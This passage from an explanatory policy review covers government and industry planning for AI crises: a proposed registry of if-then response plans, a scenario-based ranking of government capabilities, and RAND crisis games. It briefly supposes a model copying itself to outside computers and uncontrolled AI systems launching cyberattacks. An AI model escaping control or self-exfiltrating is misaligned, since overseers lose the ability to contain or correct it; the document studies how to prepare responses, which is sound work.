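Signposts and thresholds depend on somebody knowing what to do when they are reached. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect response planning. For example, nobody has agreed who should act, or how, if a model copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself.

Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their if-then plans for a shared set of scenarios. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. Companies might post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they can't carry out, that the scenarios might be too narrow, and that a full registry could create false confidence. The plans can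 still help with failures outside the listed scenarios, because a plan for shutting down a data centre quickly can work whatever the reason for the shutdown.

Mengesha and colleagues also started from the response in their paper on crisis planning. They defined a government capability as an action and its target, such as containing a deployed model. To avoid choosing only familiar dangers, they built 28 scenarios by combining yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. The scenarios covered loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. A US government planning exercise had shown the need for a wider range, since 12 of its 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

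In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities against the scenarios. Twelve of these would usually need preparation before a crisis. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under almost every rule for setting priorities. The order changed when the team counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome. Mobilising institutions could do so in 4 percent of scenarios, and containing deployed models could in 32 percent. Coordination therefore looks like a good place to start, though it would seldom end a crisis by itself.

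The team members rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each, so they put little weight on the exact ranking. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government with most of them could still fail. The method covers which capabilities a government should have, but it doesn't set triggers for when to start funding them.

### Games and models

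Mengesha and colleagues borrow principles from robust decision making, but they use human ratings instead of a model they can run thousands of times. Ziosi and colleagues say the method's suitability for frontier AI is largely untested. Its record in water planning can't show whether it suits frontier AI, because water planners had models based on physical laws.

RAND has studied artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) partly through its "Day After" crisis games, in which players act as senior US officials. In one scenario, called Robot Insurgency, they face a wave of cyberattacks and have to respond before they know whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or AI systems outside anyone's control is responsible. The right response depends heavily on which it is. RAND's lessons included the need to analyse such attacks quickly, to make infrastructure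 more resilient and to prepare plans in advance.

Each of these exercises follows a written story with one group of players at a time, so the organisers have only a few results. Unlike scenario discovery, the exercises can't show which combinations of assumptions make a policy fail. Another group might also make different choices.

One advantage of games over models is that players can do things the designers never considered. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent can think of some of them. After a game, analysts could record which assumptions changed the players' decisions, build a model that varies those assumptions, and search it for the conditions in which each policy fails.
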